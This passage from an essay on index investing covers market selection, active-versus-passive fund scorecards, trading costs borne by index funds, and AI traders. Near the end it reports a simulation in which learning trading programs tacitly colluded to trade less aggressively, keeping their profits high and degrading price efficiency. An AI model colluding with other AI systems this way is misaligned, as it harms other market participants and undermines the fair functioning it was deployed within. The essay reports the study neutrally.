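| Investors receive what their assets pay | Someone seizes or diverts his part | d |

Hens and Schenk-Hoppé state that assets are fixed and that there are no transaction costs. They first assume that nobody adds savings to the market or withdraws money from it, then note that their results also hold if everyone saves at the same rate. Evstigneev and colleagues explain that they need equal rates so that a strategy doesn't seem to perform badly only because its owner spends more.

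The model implicitly assumes that ownership is secure, since its formula for next period's wealth gives investors the payoff on whatever they bought. It also rules out the trading losses that Pedersen described, because everyone buys at a single price in each period, so a better-informed trader cannot sell to the index holder at a worse price than others pay.

### How fast selection works

Selection doesn't change the index holder's share under these assumptions, but it does concentrate other people's wealth. In the two-asset example, the unskilled trader's wealth relative to the skilled trader's halves about every 8.5 periods. If he split his money 55/45 instead of 40/60, his error would be a quarter as large, but halving would take 136 periods, sixteen times as long. For small errors, the speed of selection is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so slightly mistaken investors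 can last a very long time.

Estimates of how quickly selection works in realistic markets differ widely. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that selection against investors who are wrong about the economy's average growth rate is "excessively slow". Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, study investors who misjudge the returns on many assets. In their calibration, an investor whose estimates of expected returns are off by 20% loses almost 95% of his wealth in about 25 years, or around 11% a year.

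The number of assets helps explain the difference, because small mistakes add up. If the 55/45 trader could bet on a hundred independent events each period and misjudged each by the same amount, his relative wealth would halve in less than 1.5 periods instead of 136. AI traders that found many small errors at once might therefore take money from human stock-pickers quickly, but they would not take it from the index holder as long as the five assumptions held.

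In *Dreamtime Finance*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether a century of large financial markets has been long enough for selection to make nearly optimal strategies dominate, and answers "Not remotely." His evidence is that the prices of broad classes of assets, such as all stocks or all land, swing widely without matching changes in what those assets later pay. If Kelly investors dominated, he argues, prices would change only when expected payouts did.

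This is better evidence about the market as a whole than about the choice between similar stocks, where Hanson agrees that prices predict relative payouts very well. The finance economist John Cochrane, whom Hanson quotes, attributes the market's broad swings to changes in the returns investors demand for waiting and bearing risk, rather than to information that prices are slow to reflect.

Hanson believes the main obstacle to Kelly investing is that it is hard to keep money invested. Many people would set up trusts that grew for centuries after their deaths, he says, but many such trusts are not legally enforceable. He predicts that funds that reinvest most of their gains will eventually dominate unless the world coordinates to stop them. An index holder in that world would own almost the same portfolio as those funds, and would keep his share only if he reinvested as much of his gains as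 they did.

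## The record of index funds against active managers

Sharpe's arithmetic implies that active investors as a group should trail the market by roughly their extra costs. The number of individual funds that trail is a separate matter, which two companies report on twice a year.

S&P, which publishes the S&P 500, has issued its SPIVA scorecards (S&P Indices Versus Active) since 2002. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Most funds trailed in 2026 even though smaller companies did much better than large ones, so a manager could get ahead by buying some companies outside the index.

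Active managers do worse over longer periods. *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio, 2025) reports that 88% of large-cap funds trailed the index over the 15 years to June 2025, and 91% over 20 years. In single years from 2001 to 2025, an average of about 65% trailed it, and *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026) counts only three years in which most funds beat it.

These figures are consistent because a small disadvantage becomes harder to overcome as good and bad years average out. Suppose a fund trails by 1.5 percentage points a year on average, and its result typically varies by 5 points either way. It will trail in about 62% of single years and about 91% of twenty-year periods.

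S&P earns licence fees from index funds, so it has an interest in the outcome. Comparing active funds with an index is also slightly unfair, because an index has no costs. Morningstar, an investment research company, instead compares them with the average dollar invested in real index funds of the same type, after fees. Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40% of active funds survived and beat this average in the year to June 2026. Over ten years the figure was 25%, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026). These figures cover bond and property funds as well as stock funds. For funds that buy shares in large American companies, the ten-year figure was 13%.

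Results elsewhere are similar. Gorbatikov and Garcia-Zarate's *European Active/Passive Barometer* (2026) puts the success rate of active stock funds in Europe at 28.4% over one year and 11.9% over ten. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes SPIVA, found that 570 of 831 Australian stock funds trailed in 2025. Edwards's *SPIVA By the Numbers* reports that an average of 97% of global stock funds sold in five regions trailed over ten years. One-year results for funds that invest in their home market vary much more, from 43% trailing in China to 94% in South Africa.

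### Funds that closed

Fund companies tend to close their worst funds or merge them into better ones. A survey of the funds that exist today would therefore leave out many failures, an error known as survivorship bias. S&P avoids it by starting with the funds on sale at the beginning of the period. It counts a fund as a success only if the fund lasted to the end and beat the index.

Counting the funds that did not survive makes a large difference over 20 years. S&P's list for June 2005 had 758 large-cap funds. By June 2025, 263 were still running, and 68 of those had beaten the S&P 500. This means 74% of the survivors trailed the index, while S&P reports 91% because it counts all the funds on the original list.

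S&P's method has its own bias, because it counts every closed fund as a loser. A fund that was ahead of the index for twelve years and then merged into another counts as a loser, although its investors may have done well. The 91% is best read as the chance that a fund picked at random in 2005 would not both survive and beat the index.

### Why most accounts can lag before fees

The scorecards count funds, whereas Sharpe's arithmetic concerns dollars, and in 2025 the two measures gave opposite results for large-cap core funds, which buy large companies of all kinds. The S&P 500 gained 18% that year, according to InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026). According to Ganti, 82.5% of these funds trailed the index, and the average fund returned 14.3%. But the average dollar in them returned 19.7%, because the biggest funds did best.

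That was an unusual year, with the widest gap between large and small funds since 2008. Over the 20 years to June 2025, the S&P 500 returned 10.73% a year. The average large-cap fund returned 8.77%, and the average dollar in such funds returned 9.48%. Weighting by dollars reduces the shortfall from nearly 2 percentage points a year to 1.25.

Fees explain only part of why active managers trail their indexes. When Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty added fees back for the ten years to the end of 2025 in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, 71% of stock funds still trailed, as did 72% of the accounts that managers run for institutions such as pension funds. Managers report the institutional results themselves, so the 72% figure could be too low.

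This is consistent with Sharpe's argument that active investors as a group should match the market before costs, because a minority of the money can earn enough to make up for the rest. Suppose a market has ten companies, each worth $10 million. Nine of them return 5% in a year and the tenth returns 105%, so the market returns 15%. If ten managers each own a different company, nine of them trail the market by 10 points before fees and one beats it by 90, but together they earn the market's 15%.

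Real markets are often lopsided in the same way. In the second quarter of 2025, only 29% of the stocks in the S&P 500 did better than the index. The ten largest companies now make up more than 40% of its value, the highest concentration since the 1960s, according to 龙 (2026), in *华尔街“选股神话”持续褪色*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Holly Framsted of Capital Group, a large active management firm, says in the report that most people consider this concentration too extreme for a portfolio. A manager who spreads her money more evenly will trail the index whenever the largest companies do well.

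The example has one spectacular winner among the managers, but Ganti found that real funds with unusual results were more often far behind the typical fund than far ahead. Some of the gains that balance their losses must therefore belong to people whom the scorecards leave out. An obvious example is founders and employees who kept their shares in the most successful companies, all of whom are active investors in Sharpe's sense. Funds also keep some cash to repay departing customers, which holds back their returns when the market rises.

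### Small companies, bonds and property

Active managers have sometimes done much better with small companies, which fewer analysts follow. In the first half of 2025, only 22% of small-cap funds trailed their index, the S&P SmallCap 600. But that index fell 4.5% while the S&P 500 rose 6.2%, so a manager could beat the small-cap index by owning some larger companies. In the first half of 2026, the small-cap index rose 24% and the S&P 500 only 10%, and 69% of small-cap funds trailed their index.

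The good years may therefore show little about managers' ability to choose among small companies. Over the 20 years to June 2025, 88% of small-cap funds trailed, almost the same share as for large-cap funds. Weighted by assets, the gap was smaller, at 0.4 percentage points a year.

Bond managers have a better long-term record than stock managers. Ganti and colleagues found that only 38% of bond funds trailed their indexes over ten years before fees, but 73% did after fees. Bond returns vary much less from fund to fund than stock returns do, so a fee of half a percent can drop a fund from above its index to below it. Fees also help explain why 45% of active bond funds succeeded over ten years in Morningstar's comparison, which uses index funds that charge fees too. The results are much worse against cost-free indexes over 20 years. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*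 that between 72% and 100% of funds trailed in each of eleven bond categories.

Higher returns may also be a reward for risk. S&P's analysts list the usual ways for bond managers to earn more than the index: lending for longer, lending to weaker borrowers and buying bonds that are hard to sell. An investor could do all three without knowing which bonds are underpriced.

Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara (2026), in *Morningstar’s US Active/Passive Barometer*, give both kinds of result for the ten years to the end of 2025. The success rate counts funds, while the returns are yearly averages weighted by dollars, after fees:

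| Type of fund | Active funds that survived and won | Average active dollar | Average index-fund dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| US large growth | 3.6% | 15.7% | 17.9% |
| US large blend | 8.1% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| US large value | 20.3% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| US small blend | 15.8% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| US small growth | 37.0% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| Emerging markets | 29.1% | 8.1% | 8.0% |
| Intermediate core bonds | 41.7% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
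| High-yield bonds | 39.1% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Global property | 46.2% | 3.8% | 2.7% |

Growth funds buy companies whose profits investors expect to rise quickly, value funds buy companies that look cheap, and blend funds buy both. No more than half of active funds succeeded in any of the nine categories. Still, the average active dollar did better than the average index-fund dollar in six of them. In two of the six, large value and emerging markets, it did better only because customers had put more money into the better funds. In the other four, active funds did better on average even with large and small funds counted equally. The average active dollar had its worst results in large American growth companies, which include many of the technology giants.

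Fees are the most useful guide for choosing an active fund. In the ten years to June 2026, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds beat their index-fund rivals, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth.

### Luck and skill

Some funds beat the index for years, and a skilled manager would presumably do it again. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues tested this in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* by following one year's best funds through later years. None of the 164 large-cap funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there in every year to 2025. This is weak evidence against skill, because chance alone would have left only one in 256, or less than one fund.

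Over a shorter period the result was the opposite. Of the large-cap funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29% stayed there for the next two years, when chance would have left about 6%. Neither result is good evidence about skill, because large-cap funds include both growth and value funds, which tend to do well at different times. Of the funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, compared with only 6% of the funds that had been in the top quarter. If luck were the only influence, the two figures would be about equal.

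Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to separate luck from skill in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010). They studied American stock funds from 1984 to 2006 and adjusted each fund's returns for its style, such as a preference for small or cheap companies. They then subtracted each fund's average extra return to create imaginary funds with exactly enough skill to cover their costs. They drew months at random from this record 10,000 times to estimate how good the luckiest of these funds would look and how bad the unluckiest would look.

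The real funds did worse than the simulated ones across almost the whole range of performance. Only the top few percent did about as well as the luckiest simulated funds, so Fama and French concluded that few managers had enough skill to cover their costs. They did find some skill before costs. Those results were consistent with about one manager in six being able to beat the market by more than 1.25 percentage points a year, and about as many trailing it by that much. The average dollar in the funds earned close to the market return before costs and about one percentage point less after them.

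Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained in 2004, in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, why skilled managers might not earn their customers anything extra. Suppose a manager can make at most $10 million a year by finding mispriced shares. With a fund of $100 million, she beats the market by 10 percentage points, charges 1% and leaves her customers 9 points ahead. New customers arrive until the fund holds $1 billion. The same $10 million is now 1% of the fund, which equals her fee. Her customers earn the market return, so her past outperformance doesn't persist, and she collects $10 million a year.

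A manager's skill would then show up in dollars rather than percentage returns. Berk and Jules van Binsbergen measured it that way in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), multiplying each fund's extra return before fees by its size. They found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and that differences between managers lasted up to ten years. Most funds subtracted value, but the skilled managers ran more money. The better managers also collected more in fees, as Berk and Green's theory predicts.

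The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because in both the average customer of an active fund gains nothing over an index fund. They differ on whether the customer loses. In Berk and Green's model, customers should do as well as they would in an index fund, and Berk and van Binsbergen found roughly this when they compared active funds with the Vanguard index funds available at the time. Fama and French found that customers fell behind by about as much as the funds' costs. The S&P figures for large companies are closer to Fama and French's result, with the average dollar 1.25 points behind over 20 years, although S&P doesn't adjust for risk.

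Skilled managers profit mostly at the expense of other active investors, so an index investor's return is poor evidence about whether skill exists. None of these studies covers trading firms that invest mainly their own money, where a manager with an exceptional method has no reason to share it with customers.

### University endowments

The richest American universities can hire almost any manager and invest in hedge funds and private companies that ordinary savers can't buy. Their results are therefore a harder test for index funds than those of the average mutual fund.

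Richard Ennis, who used to advise large endowments, compared their returns with those of a mix of stock and bond indexes that had similar risk. In *Institutional Investment Strategy and Manager Choice* (2020), he found that the endowments trailed the indexes by 1.6 percentage points a year over the decade to June 2018, and that public pension funds trailed by 1.0 points. Ennis blamed the cost of hedge funds, private equity and similar investments, which had stopped providing much diversification.

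That decade was unusually good for American shares, and the universities compared better over an earlier period. Brad Barber and Guojun Wang (2013), in *Do (Some) University Endowments Earn Alpha?*, studied endowment returns from 1991 to 2011. The average endowment did about as well as a simple mix of stocks and bonds. The Ivy League and other elite universities did better, but their advantage disappeared once Barber and Wang added hedge funds and private equity to the comparison. The elite universities seem to have gained by owning different kinds of assets rather than by choosing better managers within each kind. An index fund of listed shares would have missed those gains even if it tracked its index perfectly.

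### The growth of index funds and their owners' wealth

Savers have responded to this record by putting more of their money in index funds. According to 龙, who cites the Investment Company Institute, an American trade body, active stock funds held more than three times as much money as passive ones before the 2007 financial crisis. Index funds drew level in 2020 and now hold almost two thirds of the combined assets. The comparison appears to leave out bond funds, where active managers have kept more of their customers.

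Index funds own a much smaller part of the stock market itself, roughly a fifth in the United States, because founders, households, pension funds and foreign investors hold most shares without using a fund.

Most of this growth came from customers moving money they already had, not from index investors outcompeting active ones. If nobody had switched funds since 2007, and active funds had compounded 1.25 percentage points a year more slowly than index funds, active funds would still be about 2.4 times as large. A saver who moves $50,000 from an active fund to an index fund increases index funds' share of assets without changing his own share of wealth.

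People use the record to support three claims that need different evidence. The scorecards directly support the first, that index funds beat most active managers. The evidence is strongest for large-company stocks over long periods and weaker for bonds and property.

The claim that index funds earn the market return is true, apart from small costs, of a cheap fund that holds a whole market in proportion to value. But fund companies also call funds "passive" if they track narrow or unusual indexes. Among passive funds that invest in large American companies, Armour and colleagues found that the average dollar earned 14.5% a year over ten years, while the average fund earned 13.9%. A fifth of the passive funds on sale at the start had closed by the end. A fund that matches its index can still suffer the trading losses that Pedersen described, because those losses lower the index's return too.

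The record supports the remaining claim, that owners of index funds keep their share of wealth, only if several other things are also true. Scorecards calculate returns as if the owner reinvests every dividend, spends nothing and pays no tax on gains. They also compare him only with other investors in the same kinds of securities, so they leave out fortunes made in private companies and fortunes lost because a court refuses to recognize the owner's shares.

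An investor's spending can outweigh the difference in returns that the scorecards measure. Over the 20 years to June 2025, $10,000 would have grown to about $76,800 at the S&P 500's return and about $61,200 at the return on the average dollar in active large-cap funds. The index investor would have finished a quarter richer. But if he had spent 4% of his fund each year while the active investor spent nothing, he would have finished with about $33,900, little more than half the active investor's total.

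## What faster and better-informed traders take from index holders

A trader can profit at an index holder's expense only by buying from him or selling to him. In a year when he does neither he loses nothing to other traders, however much they know. His loss therefore depends on two quantities:

yearly trading loss = fraction of the fund traded × average loss per dollar traded

In a 2025 Rational Reminder podcast interview, *Do Index Funds Incur Adverse Selection Costs?*, the finance economist Marco Sammon estimated that a fund like Vanguard's total market fund trades 8–10% of its portfolio a year. Vanguard's official turnover figure of 2.6% leaves out much of this trading. If a fund trades 9% of its portfolio in a year and loses 1% on each dollar traded, it loses 0.09% of its value that year.

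The loss per dollar depends heavily on why the fund is trading.

### Companies that join or leave the index

When S&P announces that a company will join the S&P 500, the funds that track the index have about a week to buy its shares. Other traders can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price.

Antti Petajisto's *The Index Premium and Its Hidden Cost for Index Funds* (2011) found that from 1990 to 2005, shares of companies joining the S&P 500 rose by an average of 8.8% between the announcement and the index change, while shares of companies leaving it fell by 15.1%. He estimated that these price moves cost index funds 0.21–0.28% a year, the figure Pedersen used against Sharpe.

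Most of this effect has since gone. Greenwood and Sammon (2025), in *The Disappearing Index Effect*, measured each company's return, less the index's own, from the day before the announcement to the day after the change:

| Period | Companies joining | Companies leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | +3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | +7.4% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | +5.2% | −12.4% |
| 2010–2020 | +1.0% | −0.6% |

Their data also allow a rough estimate of the yearly cost. About 24 companies joined the index each year from 1990 to 2020, and about as many left. The average newcomer made up 0.09% of the index and the average departing company 0.03%, so each year a fund bought newcomers worth about 2.1% of its portfolio and sold companies worth 0.7%. If the price moves of the 1990s were entirely a loss to the fund, they cost it 0.27% a year, which is within Petajisto's range. The moves of the last period would cost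 less than 0.03%. Kappou (2018) also reported in *The diminished effect of index rebalances* that the effect had shrunk.

The decline is surprising because funds tracking the S&P 500 bought almost none of a new member's shares in the early 1990s, but more than 6% of them by 2020. Greenwood and Sammon found that the decline is partly because most newcomers now come from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, and funds that track that index have to sell just as the S&P 500 funds have to buy. In the 2010s, shares in these newcomers fell by 1.8% on average, while shares in companies from outside S&P's indexes still rose by 5.4%.

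Index funds' purchases came to move prices less, mainly because other investors learned to supply the shares. Banks set up trading desks for index changes, and professional investors sell to the funds when a company joins an index. Even after allowing for companies that moved between indexes, a purchase of a given size moved the price only about a twentieth as much as it once had. In this case, competition between fast traders protected index holders by reducing the traders' profits.

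Tesla, which joined the S&P 500 in December 2020, was an exception. It was the largest company ever added relative to the index, and its shares rose 53% between the announcement and its addition. Sammon says a large S&P 500 fund had to cut every other holding by 1.6% to buy Tesla. If the price had fallen back to its pre-announcement level, the fund would have lost almost 0.6% of its value on that one purchase. But the shares kept rising in 2021.

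Traders might also be buying before the announcement, which Greenwood and Sammon's main measure would miss. Stocks joining the index beat it by 18.7% in the 100 trading days before the announcement in the 2010s, up from 9.6% in the 1990s. Traders may have anticipated the additions, or S&P may have become more willing to pick companies whose shares have already risen. Greenwood and Sammon think anticipation played a limited role, because returns in the last 20 days before the announcement hardly changed.

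A less favourable study by Kaitlin Hendrix, Jerry Liu and Trey Roberts, summarized by Alpha Architect, covers ten American indexes from 2014 to 2023 and leaves out companies that moved between related indexes. The other companies' share prices moved against index funds by more than 4% in the 20 trading days before the index change, then reversed by 5.7% over the following month. All three researchers work for Dimensional, a fund company that competes with index funds, but their result fits Greenwood and Sammon's finding that companies new to a family of indexes still cause problems for index funds. Funds that track small companies or narrow styles have to make many more trades for index changes than a total market fund.

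### Companies that issue or buy back shares

An index fund that owns 1% of every company has to buy 1% of any new shares and sell 1% of any shares a company retires. Companies choose the timing, and they tend to issue shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low, so the fund appears to buy high and sell low.

Sammon and John Shim studied these trades in *Index Rebalancing and Stock Market Composition*. According to Alpha Architect, the January 2025 version found that the stocks index funds bought for this reason returned about 4 percentage points a year less than the stocks they sold. Part of the gap arose because the funds bought expensive, unprofitable companies, which have tended to do badly anyway. Adjusting for such traits reduced the gap to 2.8 points.

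Sammon and Shim then built hypothetical total market funds that responded to these changes at different speeds. A fund that adjusted once a year earned 0.25 percentage points a year more than one that adjusted every quarter, and a fund that adjusted every four years beat a monthly one by 0.78 points. The 2026 version of the paper, whose abstract Alpha Architect reprints, puts the cost of the usual rules at 0.46–0.69% a year, more than ten times the fee on a cheap index fund.

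Most of this loss probably doesn't belong in the first term of the share equation, because a slow holder's share depends on his return relative to the average investor's, and Sammon and Shim compare him with a cleverer investor. If all of it did belong, it would be the largest part of that term.

Suppose a company is really worth $100 million, or $10 for each of its 10 million shares, but the shares trade at $12. The company issues a million new shares at $12, which raises $12 million and makes it worth $112 million, or $10.18 a share. An index holder with 1% of the company had 100,000 shares, really worth $1 million. He buys 10,000 of the new shares for $120,000 and ends up with 110,000 shares worth $1.12 million. The sale raised the value of his old shares by exactly as much as he overpaid for the new ones.

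An owner who bought none of the new shares would have gained $18,000, and whoever bought them instead would have borne the loss. The slower funds make this kind of gain, but not everyone can do so at once, because somebody has to own the new shares.

The two effects cancel only when the company sells the shares and the fund pays what the company receives. If a founder sells her own shares at $12 when they are worth $10, the company gets nothing, and an index holder who buys 10,000 of them overpays by $20,000 with no offsetting gain. Many indexes leave out founders' closely held shares, so index funds have to buy when a founder sells.

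Employees are often the sellers when index funds buy. In *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?*, Sammon and Shim (2024) tracked ten groups of investors in American stocks from 2002 to 2021. When index funds bought an extra 1% of a company in a quarter, the company's own supply of shares rose by 0.64% on average, and by 0.95% in quarters when index funds were net buyers. More than 80% of this response came from sources other than formal share sales and buybacks, apparently mostly from paying employees in shares and options. Most large institutions bought alongside the index funds.

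To test whether companies and index funds were just reacting to the same good news, Sammon and Shim looked at cases where customers had put money into a fund because its other, unrelated holdings had done well. For instance, a fund that owns both software and steel companies buys more steel stock after a good year for software. Companies supplied about 0.87% for each 1% of this demand, so the buying itself seems to have led them to supply shares, by raising prices.

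The result describes how companies respond to extra buying, but it doesn't explain who sold most of the shares, by dollar value, that index funds now own. Companies bought back more stock than they issued over those twenty years, measured in dollars. Still, the seller in an index fund's purchase may well be a programmer selling shares she received as a bonus.

### Money flowing in and out

When customers add or withdraw money, the fund buys or sells a little of everything it holds. A better-informed trader would like to sell it only the bad companies, but the fund buys those in the same proportion as the good ones. In Sammon and Shim's data, these purchases and sales earned an average return indistinguishable from zero. The fund still pays the ordinary cost of trading, but no one can exploit it by knowing more about one company.

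### Races measured in millionths of a second

High-frequency traders buy and sell in fractions of a second. One way they profit is latency arbitrage, which means acting first on news that everyone can see. If the price of a contract on the S&P 500 jumps in Chicago, funds and shares tied to the same index are briefly for sale elsewhere at old prices. The fastest trader buys them at the expense of whoever left the old offer standing.

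*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counts a race whenever several traders go for the same shares at almost the same moment and some fail. Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, so the study used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade and attempts to cancel that came too late. The records cover 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange.

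Traders raced over shares in the average large British company 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About 22% of all trading in these companies' shares took place in races, and six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the prizes added up to around $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

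The winners' profits from the races equal 0.53 basis points of the trading outside them, or $5.30 per $100,000 traded. An index fund that trades 9% of its portfolio each year trades $9,000 for a saver with $100,000 invested, so the saver loses about 48 cents a year. The loss may be smaller, because index funds do much of their trading in the closing auction, where speed matters less. If high-frequency traders took a hundred times as much from each trade, the saver would lose $48 a year, or about 0.05%.

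### The size of the first term

Taken together, the estimates for a cheap American index fund look like this:

| Source of loss | Yearly cost | How it could be higher |
|---|---|---|
| Fund company's fee | 0.03% | Many funds charge more |
| Companies joining and leaving the S&P 500 | Under 0.03% | 0.27% at 1990s prices |
| Share issues and buybacks | Small against the average investor | 0.46–0.69% against a slower index |
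| Customers' money moving in and out | About zero | |
| High-frequency races | 0.0005% | 0.05% if races became 100 times as costly |

A reasonable figure for c is therefore 0.05–0.1% a year, allowing a little for sales by insiders and ordinary trading costs. Funds that track small companies may be nearer the top of that range. The upper figure gives the half-life of nearly 700 years mentioned earlier. If all of Sammon and Shim's drag belongs in the share equation, c rises to about 0.7% and the half-life falls to roughly a century.

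### The Medallion fund

Some traders have become very rich, even though the sums taken from index holders are small. The best-known case is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, an American firm that trades by computer. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees.

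Renaissance has kept its Medallion fund at around $10 billion by paying out the profits. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and later bought out those it had. If $10 billion compounded at 39% a year, it would become about $195 trillion in thirty years, more than all the world's listed companies were worth when Zuckerman wrote.

Its method helps explain why. Robert Mercer, who helped run the firm, said, "We're right 50.75 percent of the time", a remark Aquilina and colleagues quote from Zuckerman's book. At that success rate, someone making equal bets at even odds gains 1.5 cents per dollar bet on average. She is only slightly more likely to be ahead than behind after a hundred bets, but almost certain to be ahead after a million, so a trader with a tiny advantage has to trade constantly.

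But her own trades also move prices. Suppose she expects to gain 0.10% on a small trade, and every $1 billion she puts into it worsens her average price by 0.01%. With $1 billion she earns 0.09%, or $900,000. With $5 billion she earns 0.05%, or $2.5 million, which is the most she can make. With $10 billion she earns nothing.

Renaissance could not carry Medallion's success over to the much larger funds it runs for outsiders, which trade more slowly. In 2020, Medallion gained about 76%, while the firm's main stock fund for outsiders lost around a fifth of its value. The S&P 500 gained 18% that year.

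A $10 billion fund that gains 66% in a year makes $6.6 billion. The American stock market was worth roughly $30 trillion in 2018, so that profit would have been about 0.02% of the market's value even if it had all come from owners of American stocks. Much of the profit came from other markets, and active traders presumably lost far more than index holders did, because they trade far more often.

### How AI investors have done so far

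Medallion already relies on machines to find patterns, so the newer question is whether today's AI systems can beat the market in ways that older programs could not. The most favourable evidence comes from tests on past data. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), Ed deHaan and colleagues built an AI analyst that adjusted the holdings of American mutual funds using only public information. From 1990 to 2020 it would have beaten 93% of the human managers and added about $17 million a quarter to what the typical manager earned above a benchmark. But no one had such an analyst in 1990, and deHaan and his co-authors acknowledge that if many funds had, they would have competed for the same bargains.

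Tests of language models on old data can also mislead, because a model trained on text written in 2024 may contain information about which companies did well in 2021. Earlier studies had also mostly tested a few stocks over short periods. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), by Weixian Li and colleagues, used more than 100 stocks and two decades of data, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. The models took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell.

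Live trading avoids the memory problem. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about two weeks Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up 22% and a DeepSeek model was up 5%, while the other four had lost between 30% and 63%. These results mostly show how much a trader can win or lose in two weeks with borrowed money, and the test didn't compare the models with a stock index.

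The AI Powered Equity ETF, which began in 2017 and used IBM's Watson to choose American stocks, trailed the S&P 500 by a wide margin over its first seven years.

Funds that invest *in* AI companies have sometimes done very well, but people usually run them. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded to bet on the growth of AI, reportedly gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 gained 6%. To separate the manager's skill from the bet on AI, an investor would have to compare such a fund with a simple basket of AI stocks. If the market returns 15%, the basket 45% and the fund 40%, the fund has beaten the market by 25 percentage points but trailed the basket by 5. In that case the manager was right about AI, but his choice of companies lowered the return.

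A successful bet on AI raises an investor's share of wealth whether or not it took skill, but the gain comes from investors who held a smaller proportion of AI assets than the market did, not from index holders.

None of this rules out much better AI investors, because the systems in these tests all date from 2025 or earlier and newer models are considerably more capable. Anyone whose AI beats the market also has the same reasons as Renaissance to keep it private. Index holders can therefore take more reassurance from how little they trade than from the absence of public winners.

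### Who pays for accurate prices

Someone still has to do the research that index investors avoid. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything research could uncover, nobody would earn anything by doing it, so people would stop and prices would no longer reflect it. The market must therefore settle where prices are wrong by just enough to cover the research costs of the people who correct them. Warren used this argument against Sharpe.

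Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests a limit to passive investing. As more people stop doing research, mistakes in prices should grow until research pays well enough to bring some of them back. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024), a literature review, reports that two newer groups of theories imply otherwise. In these theories, less accurate prices need not pull investors back into active management, and passive investing can grow further than the model suggests. The review also found that prices tend to be less efficient when there is more passive investing.

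Valentin Haddad, Paul Huebner and Erik Loualiche estimate in *How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (2025) that when some investors stop reacting to prices, others react more strongly but make up only two thirds of the difference. By that estimate, twenty years of growth in passive investing have made demand for individual stocks about 11% less responsive to price, so the same purchase now moves prices more.

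This is consistent with Greenwood and Sammon's finding that joining the S&P 500 moves a company's share price much less than it used to. Traders know in advance that index funds will buy those shares, so they can arrange to supply them. They cannot prepare this way for an unexpected purchase.

*Market Ecology of Active and Passive Investors*, by the physicists Capocci and Zhang, uses a model to illustrate how index investors benefit from other people's research. The model market contains good and bad companies. Passive investors put equal amounts into all of them. Each active investor examines one company at random, misjudges it with probability D, and invests only if it seems good. Companies that attract too little money fail, and new ones replace them.

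In a model where a fraction p of companies are good and active investors have an error rate of D, an active investor gains p − D on average and a passive one gains 2p − 1. With 60% good companies and an error rate of 20%, these gains are 0.4 and 0.2. When active investors become more accurate, more bad companies fail and both groups gain. The model leaves out prices, so Sharpe's arithmetic doesn't apply to it, and its passive investors differ from index holders because they ignore market value. But unlike Sharpe's arithmetic, it includes the effect active investors can have on the quality of the companies everyone owns.

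Bad prices harm index holders in the same indirect way, by lowering the return R for everyone. An index holder ends up poorer than he might have been but keeps his market share.

### If nearly all active traders are AIs

Sharpe's arithmetic would still hold if AIs did all the active trading, and the most capable AIs would profit mainly at the expense of the others. Index holders might even benefit. Grossman and Stiglitz argued that mistakes in prices have to be large enough to pay for research, so if AI makes research much cheaper, competition should make the mistakes smaller.

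This depends on the AIs competing, which Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) by letting simple learning programs trade in a simulated market. The programs often learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. They did this without communicating or being told to cooperate. In some cases each had learned that the others would retaliate against aggressive trading, and in others they had all stopped experimenting too early and settled on the same cautious habits. The simulated market was highly simplified, and nobody knows whether more capable AIs would do the same in a real one.

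If faster and better-informed traders took more from an index holder, he would pay when his fund traded. If AI traders took 5% of every dollar the fund bought or sold, about a thousand times what the winners of high-frequency races take now, and the fund's annual turnover was 9%, he would lose 0.45% a year. At that rate, he would lose half his share of the market in about 150 years. This would be serious over centuries, but over a working life it would have a smaller effect than moderately higher spending.

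Sammon suggests that index funds could also respond by trading more slowly, waiting six months or a year to adjust after companies issue shares, which would give the market time to correct pricing errors. In his simulations, a delayed fund would have trailed the usual index by 20–25 basis points in 1999 because it missed newly issued internet shares that kept rising. It would then have beaten the index by 40 to 80 basis points a year from 2000 to 2002. Fund managers have told him they could lose their jobs for falling 5 basis points behind their index, so few are likely to try it.

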